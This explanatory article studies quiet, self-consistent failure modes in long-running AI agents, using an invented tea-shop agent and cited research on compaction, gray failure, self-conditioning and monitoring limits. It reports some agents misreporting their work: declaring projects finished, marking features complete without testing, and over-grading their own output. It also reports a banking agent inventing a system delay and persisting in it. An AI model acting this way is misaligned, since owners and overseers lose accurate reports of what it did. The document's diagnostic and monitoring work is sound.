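# Detecting degraded but self-consistent operating modes in long-running AI agents

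## How long-running agents work and why they can fail quietly

Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The large language model (LLM) picks an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Such agents write software, answer customers and do research, often for hours with nobody watching.

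Over that length of time, an agent can settle into a way of operating that is wrong but self-consistent. It might pick up a false belief at nine in the morning and spend the rest of the day acting in ways that would be sensible if the belief were true. No error message appears, because the software hasn't failed in the usual way. An agent can drift like this because of how its loop works.

### The parts of an agent

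Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into more text, and in an ordinary agent they don't change while it works. The model can therefore use information about earlier steps only if that information is in the context, the text it receives at the current step. The context contains the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the agent), descriptions of the tools, the history so far, and any notes read back in from files.

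The program around the model is the harness. It sends the context to the model and looks in the reply for a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, such as a stock lookup or an email to send. It runs the tool, adds the result to the history and goes round again. If c is the context, a the model's output and o whatever the tool returns, one turn of the loop is

c(t+1) = c(t) + a(t) + o(t)

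where the plus sign means "append". The term to watch is a(t). The model's output becomes part of its next input, and it stays there on every later turn until something removes it.

The context has a maximum size, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), but performance declines before the context reaches that limit. Anthropic's engineers report that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, an effect known as context rot. They attribute this partly to the architecture, which relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs and ten times the text makes a hundred times as many pairs. Training data also contributes, because it contains more short sequences than long ones. The decline is gradual, which is better for performance than a sudden drop but makes it harder to notice when the decline starts.

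When the history nears the context limit, the usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the history and starts a fresh context from the summary. As of autumn 2025, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details in the summary and dropped redundant tool output. It then continued with the summary and the five files it had opened most recently. Anthropic's engineers warn that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. A standing rule can be lost this way.

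Agents also keep notes in files outside the context and reload them when needed. In Anthropic's example, a Claude model playing Pokémon over thousands of game steps kept tallies of how long it had trained on one route and how many levels its Pikachu had gained, and mapped the regions it had explored. After each context reset, it read its notes and continued playing. Some harnesses also split the work among several agents. A sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens in a search, but the lead agent reads only the sub-agent's summary of one or two thousand tokens.

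### A day in an invented shop

Suppose the owner of a small online tea shop has an agent run it day to day. The agent's one-page system prompt includes instructions to keep the shop profitable, answer customers the same day, and never discount by more than 10% without asking. The agent's tools are the shop's inbox, a stock database, a supplier's order form, the price list, and a notes file.

At 8 a.m. the harness starts a new context with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the agent's notes file from the night before. One line reads "Assam low, reorder tomorrow". The agent checks the stock, finds six tins of tea, and submits the supplier's form to request sixty more. The supplier replies that it has received the request and will confirm availability later. The agent writes "Assam restocked, 60 tins on the way" and turns to the inbox. This is a small mistake, since the request is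 not yet an order, but the tool call succeeded, so nothing in the loop flags it.

By half past twelve the agent has answered about thirty emails and its context is nearly full, so the harness compacts it. The summary lists the Assam as "60 tins arriving this week" but leaves out the supplier's wording, the only text in the context that could have corrected the slip. The supplier's message is still in the inbox, but the agent has no reason to reread it.

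In the afternoon a café asks for twenty tins by Friday. The agent checks the database, which still lists six, as it expects because the delivery isn't due yet. It accepts the order and takes payment. Two more customers buy fourteen tins between them. At five the supplier's newsletter mentions a shortage of Assam, and the agent concludes that it ordered just in time and raises the price by 8%. At six it writes "60 tins due, 34 presold" in the notes, sends the owner a cheerful daily report, and stops. That note will be among the first things it reads when it starts again at eight tomorrow.

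The owner wrote one page of the text that the agent was working from at five o'clock. Customers, the supplier and the database supplied some more, but only in answer to lookups that the agent chose to make. The agent wrote the rest, which consisted of its earlier replies, the summary and the notes. Each compaction increases the agent's share of the text because it replaces other people's words with the agent's account of them. Even clearing old tool results, which Anthropic's engineers recommend as one of the safest kinds of compaction, increases that share. They ask why an agent would need to see a raw result again deep in the history. Usually it wouldn't, but in the tea shop the raw result was the evidence.

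### Loud and quiet failure

Programmers are used to loud failures, such as a crashed process, an exception, a server timeout or a rejected tool call. Suppose that at ten past two the tea agent had tried to give a customer 15% off, but the price tool capped discounts at 10%. The tool would have returned an error into the agent's context, and the agent would most likely have offered 10% instead. Harnesses handle such failures well by retrying or restarting the process.

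The Assam mistake was a quiet failure. The agent's work was wrong, but its process kept running, every call returned a success code, and its emails were fluent and polite. A dashboard of uptime, error rates and response times would have shown no problems all day. Restarting the agent wouldn't have helped, because the new process would have loaded the same notes.

Anthropic's coding agents have produced quiet failures that are easy to recognise. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, wrapped up tasks early when it sensed its context limit approaching. An agent that stops early and hands in tidy work raises no error. The engineers added context resets to the harness, and they now cite that fix as an example of an assumption that can become outdated as models improve. A summary of Anthropic's post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists two more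 cases, one in which a later session finds existing progress and declares the whole project finished, and another in which the agent marks a feature complete without testing it from end to end.

According to *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, which summarises Anthropic's research on multi-hour coding projects, agents grade their own output too generously, most of all in subjective areas such as design. Asking an agent whether its work is good is therefore an unreliable way to catch a failure. For those projects, Anthropic settled on a harness in which a separate agent evaluates the work.

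Whether a failure is loud or quiet depends on the checks around the agent as much as on the mistake. Without the cap in the price tool, the 15% discount would have gone through unnoticed. The Assam mistake would have surfaced at the first sale if a rule had blocked sales of tins the database doesn't list. In software, tests can turn many quiet faults into loud ones, but other work has fewer such checks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index. This is evidence about quality, not drift, since a model can fall short on a fresh task with no history to mislead it. But it does mean that an agent's owner can infer rather little from the fact that a piece of work is finished.

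### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, says developers are asking agents to do work that spans hours or even days. First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* highlights two autonomous runs from a March 2026 Anthropic post. One took six hours and produced a program for making retro games, and the other took four hours and produced a browser-based music workstation.

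The better-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and they measure something else. METR gives agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled humans on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the time a human needs. In one common way of writing the curve,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR put h at around four hours and 49 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its running record of the figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. That November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant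 model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented a new round of METR's evaluations of public models. The round added tasks that take humans far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR says that a five-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs, and that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover the tea shop, which might run for a month without a task that would take a person more than twenty minutes. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because separate people could do them in parallel. The shop's jobs are also small, but they share one record, so a mistake in Monday's notes is still there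 on Thursday.

A 50% success rate is also a low bar for leaving an agent unattended, and the chance of success varies between tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. One of the metric's main developers, writing for METR (2026), points out that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. If b is 1 (chosen for easy arithmetic), Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of four hours and 49 minutes at 50% falls to about 72 minutes at 80% and about six minutes at 98%. The 98% figure is only an illustration. The same developer warns that horizons at 99% and above can't be fitted without far larger benchmarks, with something like 300 varied tasks for each band of task length.

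The exact time horizons are uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 has a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human task times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's estimate. METR puts the long-run rate at one doubling every six to seven months, though horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after it introduced the measure in March 2025.

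METR's grading is a more important limitation for studying quiet failure. Half the attempts fail at the horizon, and the score counts a crash and a confident wrong answer alike because an automatic check catches both at the end. Deployed agents often have no such check. Results were also weaker on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgment. One was designing new AI evaluations, where a useless design raises no software error. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, though newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

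### Four kinds of wrongness

The tea agent falsely believed that a request was an order, and the supplier's reply would have corrected that belief. The same loop can also go wrong in three other ways.

An agent's goal can shift during a long run. For example, an agent told to keep a shop profitable might answer many emails and fill its notes with response times. After two weeks, it is working to reduce response times while the shop's margins shrink. Its facts may all be correct, so its behavior should be compared with what the owner asked for.

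An agent can lose a rule when a summary omits it. For example, a shop's owner writes on Monday morning that the shop must not sell to a certain reseller, but that day's summary leaves the message out. On Tuesday the agent sells to the reseller, as courteously and efficiently as it does its other work.

The agent's character can also change. Its developer may have trained it to be frank and even-tempered by default, but after several hundred messages with a customer who rewards flattery, it can start to flatter. Its own recent replies then become the nearest examples of how to write the next one. By Friday, the agent answering the shop's email may behave somewhat differently from how it did when the owner switched it on, even if its stock figures are correct and its rules are intact.

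## What counts as a degraded but self-consistent mode

A false belief, a shifted goal, a lost rule and a changed character need different remedies, but an agent can run for days with any of them in the same quiet way. From here on, an agent is in a degraded mode when four conditions hold at once:

1. Its behavior is worse by a fixed reference, which may be the assigned goal, the standing rules, the true state of the world or the default character.
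2. The behavior persists after its trigger, the event that set it off, has gone.
3. Each step follows from the agent's record, which is its context plus the summaries and notes it can read back.
4. Nothing raises an error.

One incident from a real system meets all four. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that answered its owner over WhatsApp and Discord. After finishing a task, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent used the file as scratch space, but the software around it treated any text there as an instruction to reply with a bare acknowledgment code if nothing needed attention. Another component stripped that code from outgoing messages. Although every component worked as designed, the owner got no replies for 13 hours.

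The reference has to be fixed because the fault may also change the standard the agent uses to judge itself. For example, a shop agent that has drifted into prioritizing response times will score well if it judges itself by response times.

A step "follows from" the agent's notes and stated beliefs if someone who accepted them would find it sensible. This requirement is fairly loose, and other lines in the record may still contradict those beliefs.

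Errors tend to come late. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports tests in which agents tracked larger and more interdependent world states. Their picture of the world generally failed before they attempted an invalid action.

### Failures that look similar

The tea agent's misreading of the supplier's reply was at first a single mistake. If the agent had reread the reply at nine and corrected its notes, the mistake would not have persisted. It became a degraded mode when the agent began selling tins based on its own note. Most mistakes never become degraded modes because nothing later depends on them.

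A loop persists, but it's often easy to see. Models give rising probability to words they have just produced, which can lead to verbatim repetition, and a harness can catch that by comparing strings. *The cognitive companion* (2026) is mainly about a harder case, in which an agent repeats itself in new words without making progress. An owner may mistake the steady output for work. This kind of loop can also be a degraded mode if nothing flags it.

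An agent may also change course because someone told it to. If the tea shop's owner writes "clear the old stock at cost", margins will fall, but the agent will be right to comply because the owner has changed the reference it is judged against. A customer who asks for the same thing doesn't change that reference, so an agent that treats the two messages alike has a problem.

A deliberate deceiver has a reason to mislead and acts on it, while an agent in a degraded mode acts on what its record supports. The distinction isn't always clear. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) put GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in the role of a bank's customer agent and progressively blocked its honest options for handling a request it couldn't fulfil. The agent told customers that a hand-off between the customer record system and the billing module was running late. Its prompt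 described neither a billing module nor a hand-off, only a screen with a loading indicator. The researchers regard this behaviour as arising within a single conversation, not as a strategy the model carries between conversations. Although the first invention doesn't follow from the record, later replies do, because the invented hand-off is by then part of the conversation. An episode that starts as fabrication can therefore continue as a degraded mode.

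Finally, the agent's model or its inputs may have changed. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier thinking, and a new system prompt instruction to be less wordy. The model's weights hadn't changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The decline was quiet, but it lasted because its causes were still in place, and it ended when engineers removed them. Searching an agent's notes for a false belief would not have revealed those causes. However, a bad note saved during those weeks could outlast the repair, and that would be a degraded mode.

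### Metastable failure

The persistence condition has a precedent in distributed computing, the study of systems made of many cooperating machines. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) described a kind of failure they had seen over years of running such systems at scale. A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and some effect inside the system keeps it there after the trigger has passed. The researchers found these failures much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control systems, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

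The standard example is the retry storm. In a small model built by Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, a server can handle 35 requests per time step and clients send 30, so there is room to spare. Any request that goes unanswered is sent again every four steps. Now suppose a short surge leaves N requests overdue. They add roughly N/4 retries per step, and the total load is

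30 + N/4

which exceeds 35 once N is above 20. The surge can end and the clients can go back to sending 30, but the server is now spending its capacity on duplicates, more requests become overdue, and the backlog grows without limit.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that overload is only a symptom of an underlying fault, a cycle of components that would each stabilize alone but destabilize the others in doing so. Retrying a lost request is sensible, and so is having a server answer every message. Similarly, compaction and note-keeping are each useful to an agent, but in the tea shop the two together cut the agent off from the evidence that it was wrong.

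Metastable failure also suggests a way to test for persistence. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (2026) examines a problem similar to retry storms in the servers that run AI agents. These servers save time by reusing stored computation from earlier in a conversation. After a brief surge of new conversations they reuse less of it, so calls slow down, conversations stay open longer and compete for the storage, and the system stays slow after arrivals return to normal. When the experimenters terminated the conversations from the surge, service recovered within minutes. In a matching run they let those conversations finish, and the number of open conversations kept growing even after the last one from the surge had ended. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) uses the term "same-load history dependence" for what such comparisons test, which is whether the outcome depends on a past trigger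 when the later load is identical.

Both papers are about servers and don't cover what an agent believes, but the same design can be applied to agents. Two copies of the tea agent would receive the same emails from nine o'clock on, but only one would misread the supplier's reply. If at five o'clock only that copy is still selling tins that don't exist, the fault has persisted.

The comparison with servers is imperfect. A retry storm lasts only while failed requests keep generating retries, whereas a false line in an agent's notes file may persist simply because nobody deletes it. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents also have real feedback, in which old errors produce new ones. Deleting the line is enough if the agent has only stored an error, but an agent caught in feedback may write it again.

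Restarting is one of the drastic measures that can halt a metastable failure, but an agent reloads its notes.

Chance is another difficulty. Rodríguez and colleagues ran pairs of 60-turn sessions under the same conditions, and in one pair the agent fabricated in 18 turns of one session and in none of the other. A single pair is weak evidence about an agent, so the test needs many pairs.

### Gray failure

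The condition that nothing raises an error resembles gray failure, an idea from Microsoft's cloud engineers. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes large systems in which an internal observer monitors the system's health and a repair mechanism acts on what the observer finds. The paper defines gray failure as the case in which at least one program or person using the system finds it unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy.

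| | No user sees a problem | At least one user sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Observer sees health | Healthy, or a fault still too small to matter | Gray failure |
| Observer sees trouble | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, usually soon repaired |

A simple example is a server whose request handler is stuck while a separate part still sends heartbeats, which are regular "I'm alive" signals. In one case in Microsoft's cloud, virtual machines had lost most of their network connection, but their heartbeats travelled by a local route that avoided the broken part. The system managing them classed them as healthy until a customer complained.

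An observer that misses a fault can also make it worse. In another incident, a storage server was nearly full, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager, which kept sending it data. The server crashed, rebooted and received more data. Eventually the manager retired it, which put more pressure on the remaining servers, and they began to fail in the same way. Huang and colleagues describe a typical course in which a small hidden fault develops into gray failure and then into a complete breakdown, and the observer detects the problem only at that last stage.

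Monitoring for language models has the same blind spot. Ordinary tools count a request as successful if it returns a well-formed response. *FailureAtlas* (2026) gives the example of software that drops a user's message from the conversation. The model answers without it, possibly making something up, and the dashboard records 100% success.

Wu points out that gray failure leaves the observer without information, whereas a language model can turn an error into a convincing report. In one incident, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail. A logging mistake put the error messages where a nightly job expected news items, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which went to the owner as a routine digest. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing during most of the 22 incidents that Wu documented over eight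 weeks, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The evidence comes from one system, and Wu and an AI collaborator classified the incidents without independent annotators. The corpus also leaves out whatever the tests caught in time, so it shows that tests miss this kind of failure but not that they are useless.

The definition of gray failure also requires a user who sees a problem. On Monday evening, the café has a confirmed order and the tea shop's owner has a positive report. Nobody sees a problem, so the shop belongs in the table's top left cell with every healthy shop. But the agent is already in a degraded mode, even though the café won't see a problem until Friday. The four conditions therefore use a fixed reference instead of anyone's impression.

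### Can a check find the fault in the record alone?

The cheapest way to check on an agent is to have a program or a second model read its record. There is a simple argument that this can't work:

1. The check has the record as its only input.
2. The fault is a mismatch with something outside the record, such as the number of tins on the way.
3. Each step follows from the record and no error appears in it, so a healthy agent could have produced exactly the same record.
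4. Given the same text, a check raises an alarm with the same probability.
5. So the check catches the faulty agent no more often than it raises a false alarm about the healthy one.

The tea agent's context after lunch is a good example. It contained the line "60 tins arriving this week", which would also appear in the context of an agent whose supplier had confirmed the order. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) gives a physical example, a kitchen robot whose log "reads the same whether the pot sits flat or tilted" on the burner. In both examples, no reader, however intelligent, could tell the working case from the degraded one using the text alone.

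The argument is valid, but two of its premises don't always hold. The reference is sometimes in the record after all. A limit on discounts stands in the system prompt, and a check can compare the agent's offers with it. And a faulty agent's record need not be identical to a healthy one's. Statistics has a more general version of the argument that allows for this. Let d be the total variation distance between the records of faulty and healthy agents, a number from 0 (the two groups of records look exactly alike) to 1 (they never overlap). Then for any check,

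detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ d

With d at 0.3 and a false alarm rate of 5%, even a perfect check detects at most 35% of the faults. Detection therefore depends on how much trace a fault leaves, and that can change during the day. At 8:10 the tea agent's context still contained the supplier's words "will confirm availability later". Compaction then removed them, which left d close to zero. If the harness archives the full transcript, a check can read text that is no longer in the agent's context.

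The most serious objection is that the record often does contain evidence against the agent's belief. An agent that thinks its business is thriving may have looked up a falling bank balance an hour ago. Traces from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, are relevant to this objection. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, using a text-based household simulation. They collected 100 cases in which an agent had just received an important observation and then reasoned as if it hadn't, for example by continuing to look for a knife that was in plain view. To measure belief, they added a yes-or-no question to the history, compared the model's scores for the two answers, and subtracted the model's leaning when it was asked the question without the history.

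The agents had no strong view before acting. Right after acting, but before seeing the result, they held a strong and wrong belief about what had happened. Seeing the result moved that belief slightly in the right direction, but on average it stayed wrong. Adding a plain description of the true state flipped the belief, and the agents then succeeded much more often. The agents had enough evidence but failed to use it, and someone else reading the same history could have noticed. The models trained for the paper's main results had only 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, so the rate of such failures in large models may be quite different.

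*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested how well an outside reader detects safety violations by giving a language model the full transcripts of other agents' work to judge. Across 14 agent models, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations, or 38.5%. On a subset of five models, the judge also had the server's complete audit logs, but it missed the same 12 of 27 violations as before and added two false alarms. Fixed rules written in code flagged all 27, but only because a case had to be flagged by those rules to count as a violation. In this test, the judge missed violations because it overlooked evidence it had been given.

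Reading an agent's accumulated context is hard partly because, according to *Beyond Memory* (2026), it mixes evidence about past states with the agent's own intermediate judgments, which makes it hard to tell which facts still hold. Reading alone also doesn't reveal some faults. In research agents, these include unit errors and test data leaking into training, which, according to *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), someone can find only by recalculating a number from the agent's code and the true data. The judge in that project can therefore run code.

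Adding the truth to the record doesn't reliably correct the agent either. Rodríguez and colleagues inserted the correct account balance into their banking agent's context at different points. When they inserted it before any fabrication, the agent used it. After one fabricated turn, the agent acknowledged the figure but kept blaming the system, and after three it ignored the figure. Each result comes from a single trial, and at the highest pressure level the prompt forbade the agent to take back earlier claims, so some of this behavior may be obedience to the prompt.

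The argument therefore holds only for faults that leave no trace in the record. Checking the record alone can't reveal them, so someone has to look at the bank, the warehouse or the inbox. A better reader of the record can help find other faults.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the tea agent stops selling gift boxes, the shop's best seller, in October. It writes only "gift boxes delisted" in its notes. Sales fall by a fifth, and the owner can't find the reason for the delisting in the record.

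There was a good reason. A box sells for £30 and costs £20 to fill and post, so the shop earns £10 if it arrives intact. Two in five were arriving broken, and the shop refunds the full £30 for those, so it lost an average of £2 per box. The agent worked this out from the complaints in its inbox, but the harness later discarded its reasoning. Real products can also lose a model's reasoning. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 deleted the model's older thinking on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, and Anthropic says it made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive".

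The owner asked for a profitable shop and the change made it more profitable, so this isn't a degraded mode, however odd the record looks. An alarm based on sales would be a false alarm. But in January the courier improves its packaging and breakages drop to one in twenty, so a gift box would now earn £8.50 on average. The agent reads "gift boxes delisted", sees no reason to question it, and leaves them off the list. All four conditions then hold, although the agent is doing just what it did in October. If the note had read "delisted until breakages fall", the agent would have known what to look for.

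In the other case, the instruction itself is ambiguous. "Keep the shop profitable" could mean a profit every month or a profit over the year. In October a supplier offers cheap Christmas stock for payment in advance, and the agent declines because paying would mean a loss for October. The owner, who meant the year, is furious. Such ambiguity is common. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure in which an agent was asked to "show churned users", meaning customers who have left. The request didn't define "churned", so the agent counted anyone who hadn't logged in for 30 days, which wasn't the organisation's definition.

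It seems fair to call an agent's behavior degraded only if it falls short on every reading of its instructions that a reasonable owner might have intended. If the reference were whatever the owner privately meant, almost any agent could turn out to be degraded after the fact. By this standard, the agent that declined the Christmas stock isn't degraded, but its instruction was unclear and it should have asked. The standard is too lenient on agents that switch readings. An agent could plan for the year in spring, switch to monthly profit in October, and be within some acceptable reading the whole time. So once an agent has settled on a reading and acted on it, that reading should count as the reference until the owner says otherwise. The stock-trading tests of goal drift have the same problem with their prompts.

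Benchmarks have this problem too, even though their designers have time to think about the instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites an analysis of 413 failed attempts by one strong agent on three benchmarks. Nearly a quarter of the failures came from flaws in the benchmarks. In 79 attempts, the agent missed a criterion that the instruction never mentioned, and in 19, the success test contradicted the instruction.

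## How errors in the record lead to more errors

To see whether an agent's old errors produce new ones, it helps to know how often the agent would fail if they didn't.

### Independent errors

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability r, whatever has happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then

P(success) = r^H

With a per-step accuracy r of 0.99, the chance of getting every step right is 82% for 20 steps, 37% for 100 and 13% for 200. It drops below one half at step 69. For any r, the chance reaches one half after ln 0.5 / ln r steps. This is close to 0.69 / (1 − r) when r is near 1, so a reliable agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes gets about ten times as far. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) presents this as good news, because a gain in per-step accuracy that looks trivial on a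 short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, and Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* applies the comparison to METR's time horizons. Under this law, an agent's chance of making a mistake at the next step doesn't depend on how many steps it has already completed. An agent that has worked 69 steps without a mistake has the same 50% chance of getting through the next 69 as an agent that has just started.

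Real agents break both assumptions, since they sometimes correct a mistake and a mistake may change the odds of the next one. A falling success curve doesn't show whether either is happening. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, points out that a constant error rate produces the same kind of falling curve as a rising one, so researchers have to measure the error rate step by step. The steps after the first mistake also matter, because before then the agent has no errors of its own to influence it.

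### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is easy and requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. It then gets one word per turn and adds that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, the total after both is 57. The models tested were open ones from 2025 with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and most got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every step right through turn 15.

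Independent errors at a rate of about one in twenty would explain that much, but accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so one early error didn't make every later turn count as wrong. That left two possible causes of the decline, the growing length of the context and the errors in it.

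To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy between them had to come from their content. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is the effect of length. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

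Larger models performed better over long tasks. Three with more than 200 billion parameters, among them DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was clean. They still got worse when it contained errors, and this effect, called self-conditioning, tended to increase with size. The researchers' explanation is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a transcript full of wrong sums most likely continues with another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from examples, including patterns of errors.

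Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. Qwen3 models with "thinking" mode on were as accurate at turn 100 with a history of only wrong answers as with an error-free one. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right rather than continue the pattern. The harness also drops the reasoning from earlier turns, and in the traces that the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. A model can ignore its old answers in this task because the word list and every word so far are still in its context. The tea agent couldn't do the same in the afternoon because compaction had removed the supplier's reply.

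Other remedies were less effective. Plain step-by-step prompting didn't stop self-conditioning in Gemma3 models. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma3 for a while, but the extra text filled the context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, and a shorter window helped more.

The evidence from realistic tasks is rougher. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for runs in which an agent kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures resembled self-conditioning on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). But an agent also repeats its mistakes when a task is too hard for it, so some of these failures could be due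 to inability instead.

### Stored errors and new errors

Serval's experiments show an error that persists without producing others. A small model, Qwen3-8B with thinking off, processed a ledger one record at a time and began each answer with the number of records so far. Around step 100, Serval changed the count in one of the model's answers to be ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept adding one correctly to the wrong number, so the count was still ten too high some twenty steps later. In another 20 runs, every message after the change began with a reminder of the true count, and the model always returned to it within two steps.

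This kind of persistence is easy to mistake for feedback. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), models made chains of tool calls in which each call used the previous result. A Llama model from 2024 made 70% of its calls correctly in one-step tasks. In eight-step tasks, it made 54% correctly when given a correct history, but only 17% when it worked from its own.

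Most of that apparent damage from past errors came from the scoring. After one wrong value, the model could no longer reach the expected answers, because they depended on numbers hidden inside the tools. None of the 580 wrong steps led to a right one, but a model that was good at correcting itself would have scored the same. When the stored runs were rescored to give credit for continuing correctly from whatever value the model held, a past error lowered accuracy by about 15% in the Llama model and 32% in another small model, with wide margins of uncertainty. Old errors did produce new ones, but far fewer than the first scores suggested. A newer model, qwen3.6-27b, made no mistakes in 298 steps, so the test could not measure how past errors affect it.

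### Contextual drag

A wrong argument influences thinking models more than a column of wrong numbers, which they may ignore. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at the same problem they had to solve. The prompt told the models to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Across eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, accuracy typically dropped by 10–20% compared with starting from scratch. The table gives results for some of the models on hard questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

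| Model | Fresh start | One failed attempt shown | Two shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |

Each model tried only ten questions, 16 times each, so differences of a few points mean little. GPT-5 lost about six points on two other competitions. Contextual drag is therefore strong in many open models and fairly weak in the best proprietary models of 2025, though Cheng and colleagues tested the proprietary models only on mathematics.

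The new errors also resembled the old ones. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another measures how different two solutions are. The solutions that models wrote after a failed attempt were closer to that attempt than the ones they wrote from scratch, which suggests that they reused parts of its approach.

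Accuracy still dropped on most tasks when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect and warned against copying it. In responses where the model judged the attempt wrong, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B remained much less accurate. Repeatedly revising its own answer made GPT-OSS-20B gradually worse, while taking the majority answer from independent tries made it better. An agent that reviews its own notes may therefore notice an error and still follow the plan that came with it.

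Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in an attempt. Its accuracy on the AIME questions after one failed attempt rose from 18% to 41%, still below 52%, but the model became worse at using correct attempts.

### Why cleaning the record can backfire

Deleting errors from the record to prevent further errors is safe in a mathematics problem, because a failed attempt changes nothing outside the text. But an agent's mistakes can also change a database, a calendar or someone's order, and those changes remain after the harness removes the errors from the history.

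Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested how editing an agent's history affects its later work when a saved error remains in place. They collected 319 moments at which an agent had just saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They left the wrong value in place, edited the history, and had either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When the history included a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value, the model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% when it included an uninformative note of the same length. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value in the first place lowered the share from 50% to 44%, even though the model could now see the correct value. One explanation, which they leave open, is that the model uses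 the history to work out what remains to be done, and the falsified history showed that entry as finished.

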